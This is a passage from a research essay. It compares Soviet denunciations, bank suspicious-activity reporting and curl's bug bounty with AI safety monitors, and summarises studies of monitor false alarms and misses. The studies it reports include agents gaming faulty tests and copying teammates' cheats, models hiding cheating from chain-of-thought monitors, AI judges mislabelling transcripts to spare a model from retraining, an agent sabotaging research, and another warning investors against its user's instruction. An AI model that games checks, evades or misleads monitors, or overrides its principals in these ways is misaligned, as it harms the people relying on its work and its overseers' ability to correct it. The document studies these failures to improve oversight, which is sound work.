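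The American evidence up to 2006 fit the theory. Fines rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks filed more reports. Prosecutions for money laundering fell, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. But prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as prosecutors turning to different crimes.

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*. Penalties came to more than $1.3 billion. Some officials describe the result much as Takáts would expect. A criminal investigator at the Internal Revenue Service, quoted in Mondaq's *SAR quality over quantity*, warned that "if everything is important, then nothing is important". Treasury officials have acknowledged that banks felt obliged to report every borderline case and that this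 "flooded the system with noise", according to the trade publication PYMNTS. But a few large institutions file most of the reports, as Thomson Reuters points out, so the increase may reflect their habits more than those of banks in general.

The reports do have some value. Of about 1,400 FinCEN database users who answered a survey, 91 percent said the database was valuable for detecting or deterring crime. Only 11.7 percent of the investigations opened by the IRS's criminal division in 2025 began with a report from a bank or other business, but in 88.6 percent of the investigations, the main suspect appeared in at least one such report. Investigators often start with a name and search for it. False alarms about other people take up little of their time, because they never open those reports. The crying wolf problem is worse for teams that read through new reports looking for leads, and the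 reviewers of an AI monitor's flags are usually in that position.

FinCEN doesn't say how many reports concerned a real crime, so we can't tell from these statistics whether precision has fallen. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to testing this by comparing Italian banks before and after the authorities inspected them. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, particularly when the authorities then took some action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

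The Italian inspections are evidence that pressure on banks doesn't always produce junk reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which banks need some pressure to look at all. An inspection might push a lazy bank into doing its job. But the evidence doesn't show that pressure can be increased without limit, since the Italian inspections may have been much milder than an American fine.

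*A Rational Choice Explanation for Stalin's “Great Terror”* (Lskavyan, 2007) uses a similar model, in which the Soviet Union is a firm whose owner can't tell which workers are shirking, though the workers can. The owner threatens to punish somebody at random unless someone exposes a shirker. Under some assumptions, nobody shirks, and anybody who saw a colleague shirking would report it.

In the model, this penalty for silence works perfectly, but only because workers can't report shirking that didn't happen. If they could make it up, the safest course would be to accuse a colleague before the owner picked a victim. The Soviet workers who voted on a list of "wreckers" so that they could go home did roughly this. Even when everyone in the model is honest, if nobody shirks, there is nobody to expose, and the owner has to carry out his threat against innocent people.

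### Paying for security flaws

Unlike a bank fine, a bug bounty pays for correct reports, and it carries no penalty for missing a problem or being wrong. The best-documented recent failure of a bug bounty is at curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations.

Curl began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019, through the company HackerOne. It paid roughly $500 for a minor flaw, $2,500 for a moderate one and almost $5,000 for a serious one. For years this seemed to go well. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg counted 477 reports. The team had confirmed 73 of them, or 15.4 percent, and paid an average of $1,220 per flaw. He later credited the bounty with 87 confirmed flaws in all.

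In 2025 the share of reports that were confirmed fell below 5 percent. Language models had written many of the reports, which gave plausible accounts of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg called these reports "AI slop".

The threshold formula may explain why the same reward worked for years and then stopped. People paid nothing for a false alarm, but they had to write the report. If writing it took $200 worth of their time, an average reward of $1,220 made it worthwhile only when the chance of success was above 16 percent. If a language model cuts that cost to $5, a chance of 0.4 percent is enough. The effort of writing had acted as an unplanned charge for false alarms, and AI removed it.

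The bounty also affected how people described the flaws they reported. More serious flaws earned more, and Stenberg complained in a talk covered by LWN, a Linux news site, that people labelled every report critical. To discourage bad reports, he added a form asking people whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

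Some people suggested an entrance fee, which is close to what Takáts recommends for banks. Stenberg rejected it because collecting small payments worldwide would be a lot of work and a fee would deter people with real flaws to report. Instead, he ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith.

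Money was probably not the whole explanation. According to HackerOne's figures, other open source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had no meaningful increase in reports over the same year. Stenberg still suspected the money was a large part of it, but admitted he didn't know why curl had suffered more than the others.

Reports dropped sharply in February, after curl ended its bounty. But curl had also stopped taking reports through HackerOne, and Stenberg wondered whether the people sending slop just hadn't found the new address yet. On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. This was a rough test of his idea, and the slop did not come back.

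By April, the reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Nearly all of them had been written with the help of AI, but the share confirmed was back to 15 to 16 percent, as in the years before the flood.

Better AI tools probably explain most of the improvement in accuracy, though people hoping for easy money may well have left when the bounty ended. The tools were getting better at finding real flaws, and developers from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same change. Those projects had not all just abolished a bounty. One of them, Ruby, had been paying for reports and had never had curl's flood. The volume of reports also rose after curl's bounty ended, so the reward is hard to blame for that increase.

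People were also willing to look for flaws without being paid by curl. The project confirmed 87 flaws in the almost seven years it paid bounties. It confirmed 81 in 2026 up to November, when it offered a bounty for only the first month of the year.

Higher precision did not reduce the team's work. The number of reports doubled and 15 percent were confirmed, so the team received about 1.8 times as many unconfirmed reports as in 2025. Many of these described real bugs that were not security flaws, but the team still had to read them, and the reports were now long and detailed. In May Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on reports and that his wife had become worried about his working hours.

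The maintainers eventually limited the attention they gave to reports, and in July they accepted no reports of security flaws. This was risky because people were reporting important flaws. In October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced an early release to fix 22 flaws, one of them more serious than any the project had published in three years. Later that month, the team began asking people to report minor and moderate flaws in public so that outsiders could help judge them.

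Exaggerated reports also continued without a bounty. In November Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team agreed with five of them, or 11 percent. Another 36 were real bugs but not security flaws, three were not bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The team had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the disagreement. The scanner was good at finding problems, since 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, but it was much too quick to call them vulnerabilities.

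## What has been measured in AI monitors

One could test whether rewarding flags makes a monitor less accurate by training two copies of the same model, rewarding only one of them for flags, and comparing their mistakes. Researchers have run only approximations of this experiment, mostly with models that check mathematics or code.

Most published error rates come from monitors that follow written instructions or learned from labelled examples, so they measure accuracy before any training with rewards. The direct evidence about the effects of rewards comes from critics, models that developers train by reinforcement learning to find faults in another model's work.

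### Monitors that follow written instructions

For AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues collected examples of three kinds of misbehaviour, each with matching benign samples. The safety cases (1,172 samples) include answers to harmful requests and insecure code. In the sycophancy cases (962), a model abandons a correct answer because of a misleading cue, such as a user insisting on a wrong answer. In the specification gaming cases (876), a model exploits a loophole in how its work is graded, for example by adding a note meant to sway an automatic reviewer.

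Across 22 models tested as monitors, miss rates ran from under 10 percent to about 70 percent. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. The correlation between the two rates was −0.54, so some monitors were still better than others on both measures.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Yang and colleagues tested four of the models with a prompt that asked for a plain verdict, one that asked for quoted evidence, and one that included a few labelled examples. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate.

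| Monitor | Plain verdict | Quoted evidence | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

When the prompt demanded quotations as evidence, false alarms rose by 12 to 22 percentage points in three of the four models, even though the prompt also told the monitor to be conservative and not to speculate. Yang and colleagues suggest that monitors over-interpret text that looks suspicious and is easy to quote. The longer prompt also told the monitor to identify "any misbehavior", which may have raised false alarms as much as the demand for quotations did. The fourth model, Qwen3-14B, improved on both measures.

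These models gained nothing by flagging, so a high false alarm rate is not in itself a sign of a bad reward. It can still make a monitor nearly useless. With plain instructions, about 2 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's flags would be correct if only 1 percent of the outputs were unsafe and its error rates stayed the same.

Its error rates would probably change, because the benign samples in the test are unusually hard to recognise. Many are answers to prompts designed to tempt a model into cheating. In some of the safety cases, the "benign" answer is the one that human raters preferred out of two answers to a harmful request. It may only be the less harmful of the two, in which case flagging it is not really a mistake.

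False alarms can be much rarer in ordinary use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a monitor for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When Codex asks to act outside the restricted area of the computer it works in, a separate agent running on GPT-5.4 approves or denies the action. In a sample of OpenAI's own traffic, the monitor approved 99.1 percent of the requests that users had approved. If the users were always right, its false alarm rate was 0.9 percent. But the users were probably wrong at times, since the team says that people sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand, so some of the denials may have been correct.

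Real traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure misses, so the team used artificial ones. The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of the cases in which an agent went further than it should have, for example by weakening security settings. The miss rate of about 10 percent may not hold for real cases.

### When the watched model describes its reward

Monitors often read the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This helps only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) found that it often doesn't when the reward is faulty.

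Researchers trained pairs of models on three tasks, giving one model in each pair a correct reward and the other a faulty one. In the writing task, the prompt set a word limit and the faulty reward went to responses that exceeded it. In the coding task, the faulty reward went to programs that passed some but not all tests. The third task was to compare answers from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude that people had liked equally, and the faulty reward went to judgements that favoured Gemini.

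On average, the models with faulty rewards cheated in 87 percent of their outputs by the end of training. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged 18 percent of the cheating. Models that wrote three times the permitted number of words still reasoned mainly about staying within the limit. A more capable monitor helped little when the reasoning contained no sign of cheating.

Yan and Hewitt next tried to make the model's reasoning more informative. They showed another model a selection of outputs with their rewards and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. They trained the original model again with this description in half of the prompts, so that it learned to mention the reward in its reasoning even when the description was absent. The monitor then flagged 85 percent of the cheating.

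It also raised more false alarms against the correctly trained models, most of all in the judging task. Because people had liked the two answers equally, the correct reward was for rating them as equal. The stated goal was to get as close as possible to an exact tie, "regardless of response quality". A model that repeats this in its reasoning sounds as if it is ignoring its instructions to judge fairly, and the monitor flagged it. A human reviewer who did not know how the answers had been chosen might well have flagged it too.

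Some of the other apparent false alarms came from how Yan and Hewitt defined cheating. In the coding task, a model could say that it needed to write a buggy program and then write one that failed every test. Yan and Hewitt did not count this as cheating, because the faulty reward required passing at least one test, so a monitor that flagged the model was marked wrong even though it had correctly identified the model's aim. This definition does not explain the false alarms against correctly trained models.

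### Monitors trained on labelled examples

Fine-tuning can make a monitor very accurate on the kind of misbehaviour it has studied. It can also ruin the monitor for other kinds. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on different parts of their training data. The results for the larger one, Qwen3-8B, include these:

| Training data | Insecure code: misses | Insecure code: false alarms | Gaming in code: misses | Gaming in code: false alarms |
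|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 39.5% | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| Insecure and secure code | 0.3% | 2.9% | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| Sycophancy in question answering | 5.6% | 76.3% | 15.2% | 79.0% |

After training on code with and without security holes, the monitor could tell the two apart almost perfectly. But it approved nearly all programs that gamed their tests. Training on sycophantic answers made the monitor flag more than three quarters of the harmless code.

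After training on all the data, the monitor still missed 77.9 percent of the gaming in code, much more than with no training. The miss rate of the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also rose on this category, from 49 to 70 percent.

A monitor can therefore flag too readily or hardly at all without being rewarded for either. The cause is hard to identify from these results. Yang and colleagues balanced the good and bad samples in their test but did not require the same balance in the training data, so the mix of training labels may have taught the monitor which verdict to give in unclear cases.

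### CriticGPT and the invention of faults

In the best-known early experiment on rewarded critics, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on faults in code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. They asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, with instructions to favour those that were accurate, thorough and concise and that avoided nitpicking. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions became CriticGPT's reward. Inventing a bug or missing a real one would lower the reward if a contractor was likely to notice.

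CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each example. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. But it invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did, and McAleese and colleagues described the rate as "still quite high".

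ChatGPT, which had not been trained specifically as a critic, invented faults even more often than CriticGPT, so training with this reward seems to have reduced false alarms. It also made the critic more cautious, and CriticGPT was sometimes less thorough than ChatGPT on bugs that people had already caught. But ChatGPT had received more training overall. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT caught more bugs and made fewer false claims.

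CriticGPT's accuracy depended on what its graders knew. A contractor who had just described a bug could easily tell whether a critique mentioned it, but might overlook a different fault in the same program. When contractors ranked critiques of code without an inserted bug, they agreed with each other less, and critics trained only on those rankings were much worse. CriticGPT also learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

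McAleese and colleagues also found a way to adjust, after training, how many faults a critique points out. For each program, they generated 28 candidate critiques, scored each one as its predicted rating plus a weight times the number of passages it criticised, and used the one with the highest score. Raising the weight is similar to rewarding the critic for each flag, except that it only changes which critique is chosen and does not train the critic.

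Longer critiques were more thorough but contained more spurious claims. The researchers could adjust this balance by changing the weight, but they did not know which balance was best for training other models. Having people edit the critiques worked better than choosing a shorter list. Contractors working with CriticGPT often deleted some of its comments. Together they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

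The value of a critic's flags also depends on what reviewers find without them. CriticGPT reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time. Most of CriticGPT's flags did not lead to a much lower rating, but they helped people find serious faults that the first contractor had missed. Some of the difference could come from contractors believing a critique that was wrong.

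### Rewards for correct verdicts

Later researchers often trained critics on problems with known answers, so they could reward verdicts for being right rather than for pleasing a human grader. In *Critique-RL* (2025), for example, a small critic's accuracy in judging solutions to mathematics problems rose from 66.5 to 75.7 percent over 300 steps of the first stage of reinforcement learning. *RefCritic* (2025) combined a reward for correct judgements with one for criticism that helped another model improve its answer.

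A developer can get the right answer about a program by running the code. *ExecuCritic* (2026) reports no sign of a critic exploiting its reward, and suggests this may be because the critic was tied to the results of such tests. The method needs a test that software can run, and many of the judgements a safety monitor has to make have no such test.

Even a monitor rewarded for being right can learn to flag almost everything. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, with a reward that depended only on whether the verdict matched the truth. In one experiment, about 75 percent of the solutions in the training data were wrong, and the model quickly began rejecting nearly every solution.

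Rejecting every solution earned the reward 75 percent of the time, so a model that judged each solution and was right less often than that would earn more by rejecting them all. When the researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, rejecting everything earned the reward only half the time, and the problem went away.

With balanced data, the reward improved the verifier. The researchers used the verifier to choose among 16 attempts by another small model at each problem. The chosen answer was right 58.2 percent of the time, up from 55.5 percent before the verifier's reinforcement learning. A simple majority vote was right 55.7 percent of the time.

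This is the closest published result to the Soviet problem, but the reward did not favour flags. Correct approvals and correct rejections earned the same reward, and the monitor leaned toward rejection because wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones. If a developer trained a safety monitor with the same reward on ordinary traffic, where perhaps 1 percent of outputs are unsafe, approving everything would be right 99 percent of the time. The monitor might then learn to flag nothing.

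### Fewer false alarms, more misses

OpenAI has since moved from CriticGPT to a code reviewer that can search a whole project and run programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that they knowingly accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to make comments that maximise

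*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

This formula resembles the earlier threshold calculation, but it also deducts for the time somebody spends checking each comment, including the correct ones. The team presents it as a description of useful comments and does not say it was the reviewer's training reward.

Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. This is only a rough guide to precision, since a programmer might ignore a correct comment or change the code just to resolve a wrong one. The team accepts over-sensitive models for grading code during training, unlike for reviewing programmers' work, because no programmer has to read those flags. However, it warns that a model trained to score well with such a grader may become too cautious.

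Pressure to remove false alarms can also remove real findings. In *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026), an AI agent wrote programs that search code for vulnerabilities, and a critic flagged findings that looked like false alarms. After this feedback, the agent eliminated 665 findings, 97 of which (15 percent) were real vulnerabilities. The critic also flagged vulnerabilities the agent had supposedly missed, and 61 percent of these were real.

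### Paying for flags remains untested

None of these critics received a reward for each flag regardless of whether it was right. The prediction that a critic rewarded this way would flag almost everything is theoretical, but the mathematics verifier makes it more believable because it shows how quickly a model can learn to reject everything when training rewards that. CriticGPT's adjustable score shows that favouring longer lists of faults brings in more invented ones, but not that a critic would learn to invent faults if training rewarded it for each fault it reported.

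The claim that a monitor would learn to flag harmless things that fool its reviewers is also only a prediction. CriticGPT had a related failure, neglecting errors that were rare in its training, but its contractors had descriptions of the inserted bugs to check against. A fair test would use reviewers with known blind spots and measure whether the monitor's false alarms became more concentrated in those areas.

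An experiment on a different kind of misbehaviour suggests that first training the monitor to be honest may not be enough to prevent all this. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow rules that included avoiding harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

Halfway through this second stage of training, the model gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests, compared with 82 percent for a copy that had never learned the rules. By the end, the two rates were about the same. Continuing to reward the model for following the rules on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65 percent.

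Before 92 percent of its harmful answers, the model that had learned the rules argued that they did not apply, for instance because a homemade knife was only a small weapon. The other copy did this before 34 percent of its harmful answers. A monitor rewarded strongly enough for flags might similarly produce reasons to treat a harmless output as unsafe, and those reasons could convince a reviewer. Khursheed and colleagues did not train monitors, so this is an extrapolation.

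### Agents that report people unasked

Some AI agents report wrongdoing without being asked, so they resemble Soviet denouncers more closely than monitors do. Researchers have mostly measured how often this happens. SnitchBench, for example, gives a model evidence of wrongdoing and checks whether it tries to contact the authorities or the press. Its grading instructions, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, count emails to government addresses but not messages to a company's own compliance office. The score therefore measures how readily an agent goes outside the company, not how accurate its accusations are.

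*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* uses more varied staged misconduct and finds that how often models report it differs widely between model families. When the misconduct is scripted, a model that reports it is reporting a real offence. To measure how often agents accuse the innocent, researchers would need similar scenarios in which the suspicious evidence has a harmless explanation.

*Why did my model do that?* describes a test in which a model had documents to support an accusation. Its task was to improve an email asking investors to fund a company based in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to watch and target the population. Given the same evidence, the model added a warning to the email on some runs, refused the task on others and sometimes just improved the text.

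In some settings, failing to report may be more common than making false accusations. Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, gave 16 recent models a scenario in which evidence of fraud and violence threatened a company's profits. Most of the models suppressed the evidence. Training agents to report less in order to prevent false accusations could make this worse.

In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, OpenAI researchers Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they were secretly misbehaving. With GPT-4.1, the share of attacks that succeeded undetected fell from 56 to 6 percent. That figure would be just as low if the agent also reported itself when it had done nothing wrong, so it has to be read alongside the rate of false confessions.

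*AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay in favour of letting AI systems report misconduct, acknowledges that developers have not yet trained these systems to match their reports to the strength of the evidence. It says that developers probably could, and that better general reasoning would probably help.

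## Where AI monitors differ from human informants

Some Soviet citizens made false reports to get a neighbour's room or to hide that a relative was in a labour camp. An AI monitor has neither motive, but it can pick up other tendencies in training, and its mistakes can be harder to notice than a person's.

### Motive

In Bergemann's volunteer model, people denounce rivals in their own community. An AI monitor has no rivals, so this source of false reports largely disappears.

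Bergemann's coercion model fits monitors better. In that model, people report what they think the authorities want to hear. Training similarly pushes a monitor towards whatever the developer's formula scores highly. The monitor can then learn a habit that nobody intended, as the mathematics verifier did when it began to reject nearly every solution.

Rewards can also unintentionally teach a monitor not to flag problems. *VULPO* (2025) rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for naming the correct type of security flaw in a piece of code, or for correctly saying that there was none. Naming the type was much harder, so the model learned to call all code safe.

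A Soviet informant who invented enemies usually knew it, and could stop when the political mood changed. A monitor that has learned to raise false flags will keep doing so until the developer retrains it or changes its instructions. The Soviet example applies less to monitors where it depends on informants' grudges and greed, but a badly chosen reward is just as dangerous.

A monitor's verdict can also depend on what will happen to the model it is judging. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping to maintain a citizen surveillance system. The judges had to say whether the model had complied, and the correct answer was always no. In one version of the prompt, developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such refusals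 out of future models. Claude Opus 4.8 then gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of its calls. When the "compliant" label carried this consequence instead, it gave the wrong label in 3.3 percent.

The researchers chose transcripts about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important. Four models from other companies gave the wrong label in only 1.1 to 14.4 percent of calls under the first prompt. With a stricter definition of compliance, Opus 4.8 was right 92.2 percent of the time. The wrong labels protected the model under review, so the judges behaved more like the party leader in Ivanovo who refused to approve arrests than like a false denouncer. A developer who punishes models for being flagged might get fewer flags than the evidence justifies.

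### Pressure from other agents

An AI monitor cannot be arrested, so it might withstand the kind of pressure that made Soviet workers vote for a list of "wreckers". *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how far AI agents follow one another, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was a separate session of an AI model, usually GPT-5.6 Luna, and nearly all of them were writing code, not monitoring it.

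Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Of those that could see a record of a teammate cheating and the system accepting the result, 94 percent cheated. The rate was 4 percent among agents that saw only honest work.

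Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which no submission carried a label, where 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

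This may not have been social pressure. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. Agents with no teammates cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Much of the effect may come from learning how to cheat and that the system tolerates it, which doesn't require a group. Soviet citizens could learn something similar by watching denunciations lead to arrests while the denouncers went unpunished.

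Objections worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record didn't say what had happened to an earlier cheat, compared with 82 percent when it showed that the system had accepted it.

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six open models as monitors. Each model judged whether pieces of text were safe, then judged them again after seeing a message in which six imaginary colleagues gave their opinion. Models switched 75 percent of the time when the colleagues contradicted them by saying "unsafe", but only 17 percent of the time when the colleagues contradicted them by saying "safe". These figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different mixtures of texts and models. Still, the models leaned towards accusation although they had nothing to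 lose by disagreeing. Safety training may have made them cautious, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

Hu and Qu also combined the six models' verdicts by majority vote. The panel wrongly flagged 43 percent of the harmless texts when the imaginary colleagues abstained, and every harmless text when the colleagues called it unsafe. Most of these models were small and are now old. Of the newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini changed between 8 and 20 percent of its correct "safe" verdicts, depending on the dataset, and GPT-5.4-mini changed between 12 and 58 percent.

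AI monitors' freedom from fear is less of a safeguard than it seems, and the Soviet warning applies well here. The developer can remedy this simply by keeping monitors from seeing each other's verdicts, whereas the organisers of a Soviet factory meeting wanted workers to hear each other's judgements.

### Testing

A police chief could check an informant's accuracy only by comparing the reports with other sources, one case at a time. He couldn't test the informant on a thousand cases with known answers, or get a fresh opinion on a case the informant remembered. A developer can do both with an AI monitor, and the results apply to every copy of it.

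A developer can also find out why a monitor errs by changing one incentive and rerunning it, which historians can't do with Muscovy's denunciations. Lynch and colleagues changed what the prompt said about how the label would be used and kept the transcript the same, so they could attribute the change in verdicts to the stated consequence.

Even the reward can be tested before anyone trains a model with it, whereas Stalin had no comparable way to try out Order 00447. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), researchers trained coding models using a set of tests that let some wrong programs through. Their audit of the tests before training predicted well where the reward would later go to programs that failed a stricter set of tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match).

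AI monitors are easy to test, which weakens the Soviet warning a good deal. This depends on the monitor behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use, which is hard to confirm. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Its suspicion made little visible difference, but 20 runs are too few to be sure.

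### Agreement between monitors

If three informants who have never met report the same thing, an officer has good reason to believe it. Matching reports from three copies of one monitor are much weaker evidence, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

Researchers measure this by asking how many fully independent judges would provide as much information as the panel does. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *s*, the answer is approximately

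*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*s*].

The panel is worth all *k* judges if their errors are unrelated (*s* = 0), but only one if they all make the same errors (*s* = 1).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had AI judges classify how two sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other.

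| Study | Panel | Judges | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each used with two prompts | 10 | 3.75 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading commercial models | 6 | 1.88 |
| Hossain and colleagues | The six commercial and five open models together | 11 | 3.83 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 9 | 2.18 |
| Kohli | People (an estimate that treats them as interchangeable) | 10 | 5.79 |

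Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1 percent of these. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent.

Hossain and colleagues also trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Ten judges as closely related as these two would be worth about 2.3 independent ones. Identical copies reading the same text under the same instructions might be worth barely more than a single judge.

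Buying monitors from several companies may add little independence, since the errors of leading models from different companies were about as strongly correlated as those of Google's three Gemini models. Adding small open models made the panel more independent, but by majority vote it chose the right answer 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

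When AI monitors share errors, a developer could easily mistake their agreement for proof, which strengthens the Soviet warning. Shared errors distinguish monitors from the witnesses in careful police work, but Soviet witnesses in 1937 were often far from independent too. One interrogator might have produced several confessions to the same plot.

### Cost and scale

An informant had to meet an officer or write a report, and the officer had to deal with it. The time this took limited the number of reports. An AI monitor can raise thousands of flags at almost no cost, but there are too few people to check them.

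Anthropic's scanner reported 45 suspected vulnerabilities in curl in a single automated email. Stenberg passed them on to the team over several days to lessen the impact. When he wrote about them, 11 of the bugs still needed fixing. The team couldn't safely ignore such reports, because the same scanner had found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. That vulnerability could, in rare conditions, have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer.

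AI reviewers could take over some of this work. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment wrongly approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But a reviewer also has to recognise false alarms, and an AI reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the monitor will let many of these through. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the GPT, Claude and Grok judges all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

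Flagging takes an AI monitor little effort and exposes it to little risk, which is another reason to take the Soviet warning seriously. Soviet denouncers had to write a letter or speak up at a meeting, and some of them ended up in prison.

### Harm

A false denunciation under Stalin could get someone killed, whereas a false flag from an AI monitor usually stops a program or wastes a reviewer's time, and the developer can reverse the decision. A rate of false alarms that would be intolerable in a court may therefore be acceptable in software. This difference weakens the warning from the Soviet case more than any other does.

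The exception is a flag that accuses a person. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a payment to himself. In one run it warned his investors, although he had told it to stop. The researchers had written the founder as guilty. If the model had been mistaken about a real person, it could not have taken the warning back.

False flags can also do damage if the developer uses them in training. Suppose the developer penalises a model for every output that a monitor flags, but only 15 percent of the flags are right. About 85 percent of the penalties then fall on harmless outputs, and the model may learn to refuse ordinary requests that look suspicious.

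It is uncertain how serious this would be in practice. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports that faulty tests added 8.37 percentage points of undeserved reward, and that about half of the disputed programs examined were wrong. Yet it found no change in the models' ability to solve new problems. Those tests were approving bad work, as a monitor does when it misses a violation, so false alarms might have a different effect.

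Even when a monitor's flags are correct, using them in training can teach a model to hide its misconduct. Vaid describes an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and the training reward depended partly on what it found. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention. Soviet citizens also learned to keep dangerous thoughts to themselves. Their silence could still be useful to Stalin, whereas a developer needs to know what the model is doing.

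### What the authorities want from reports

A repressive state can benefit from denunciations even when people make them for selfish reasons. Bergemann points out that anyone who files a report acknowledges the state's right to judge the matter, and that many reports make the regime look popular. Yezhov wanted figures on citizens' denunciations for much the same reason. A developer trying to find unsafe outputs gets no such benefit from false flags, so it has good reason to correct a monitor that raises too many of them.

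The contrast isn't complete, because Stalin also wanted reliable information. According to Harrison, Stalin kept a modest number of investigators and divided them among specialised agencies so that they would inform him without becoming a rival power. His successors still believed in hidden enemies, but the police became more careful once these leaders required independent facts pointing to a particular person's guilt before an arrest. Likewise, a developer's preference for true flags will make little difference unless it affects how the monitor is rewarded and what reviewers accept.

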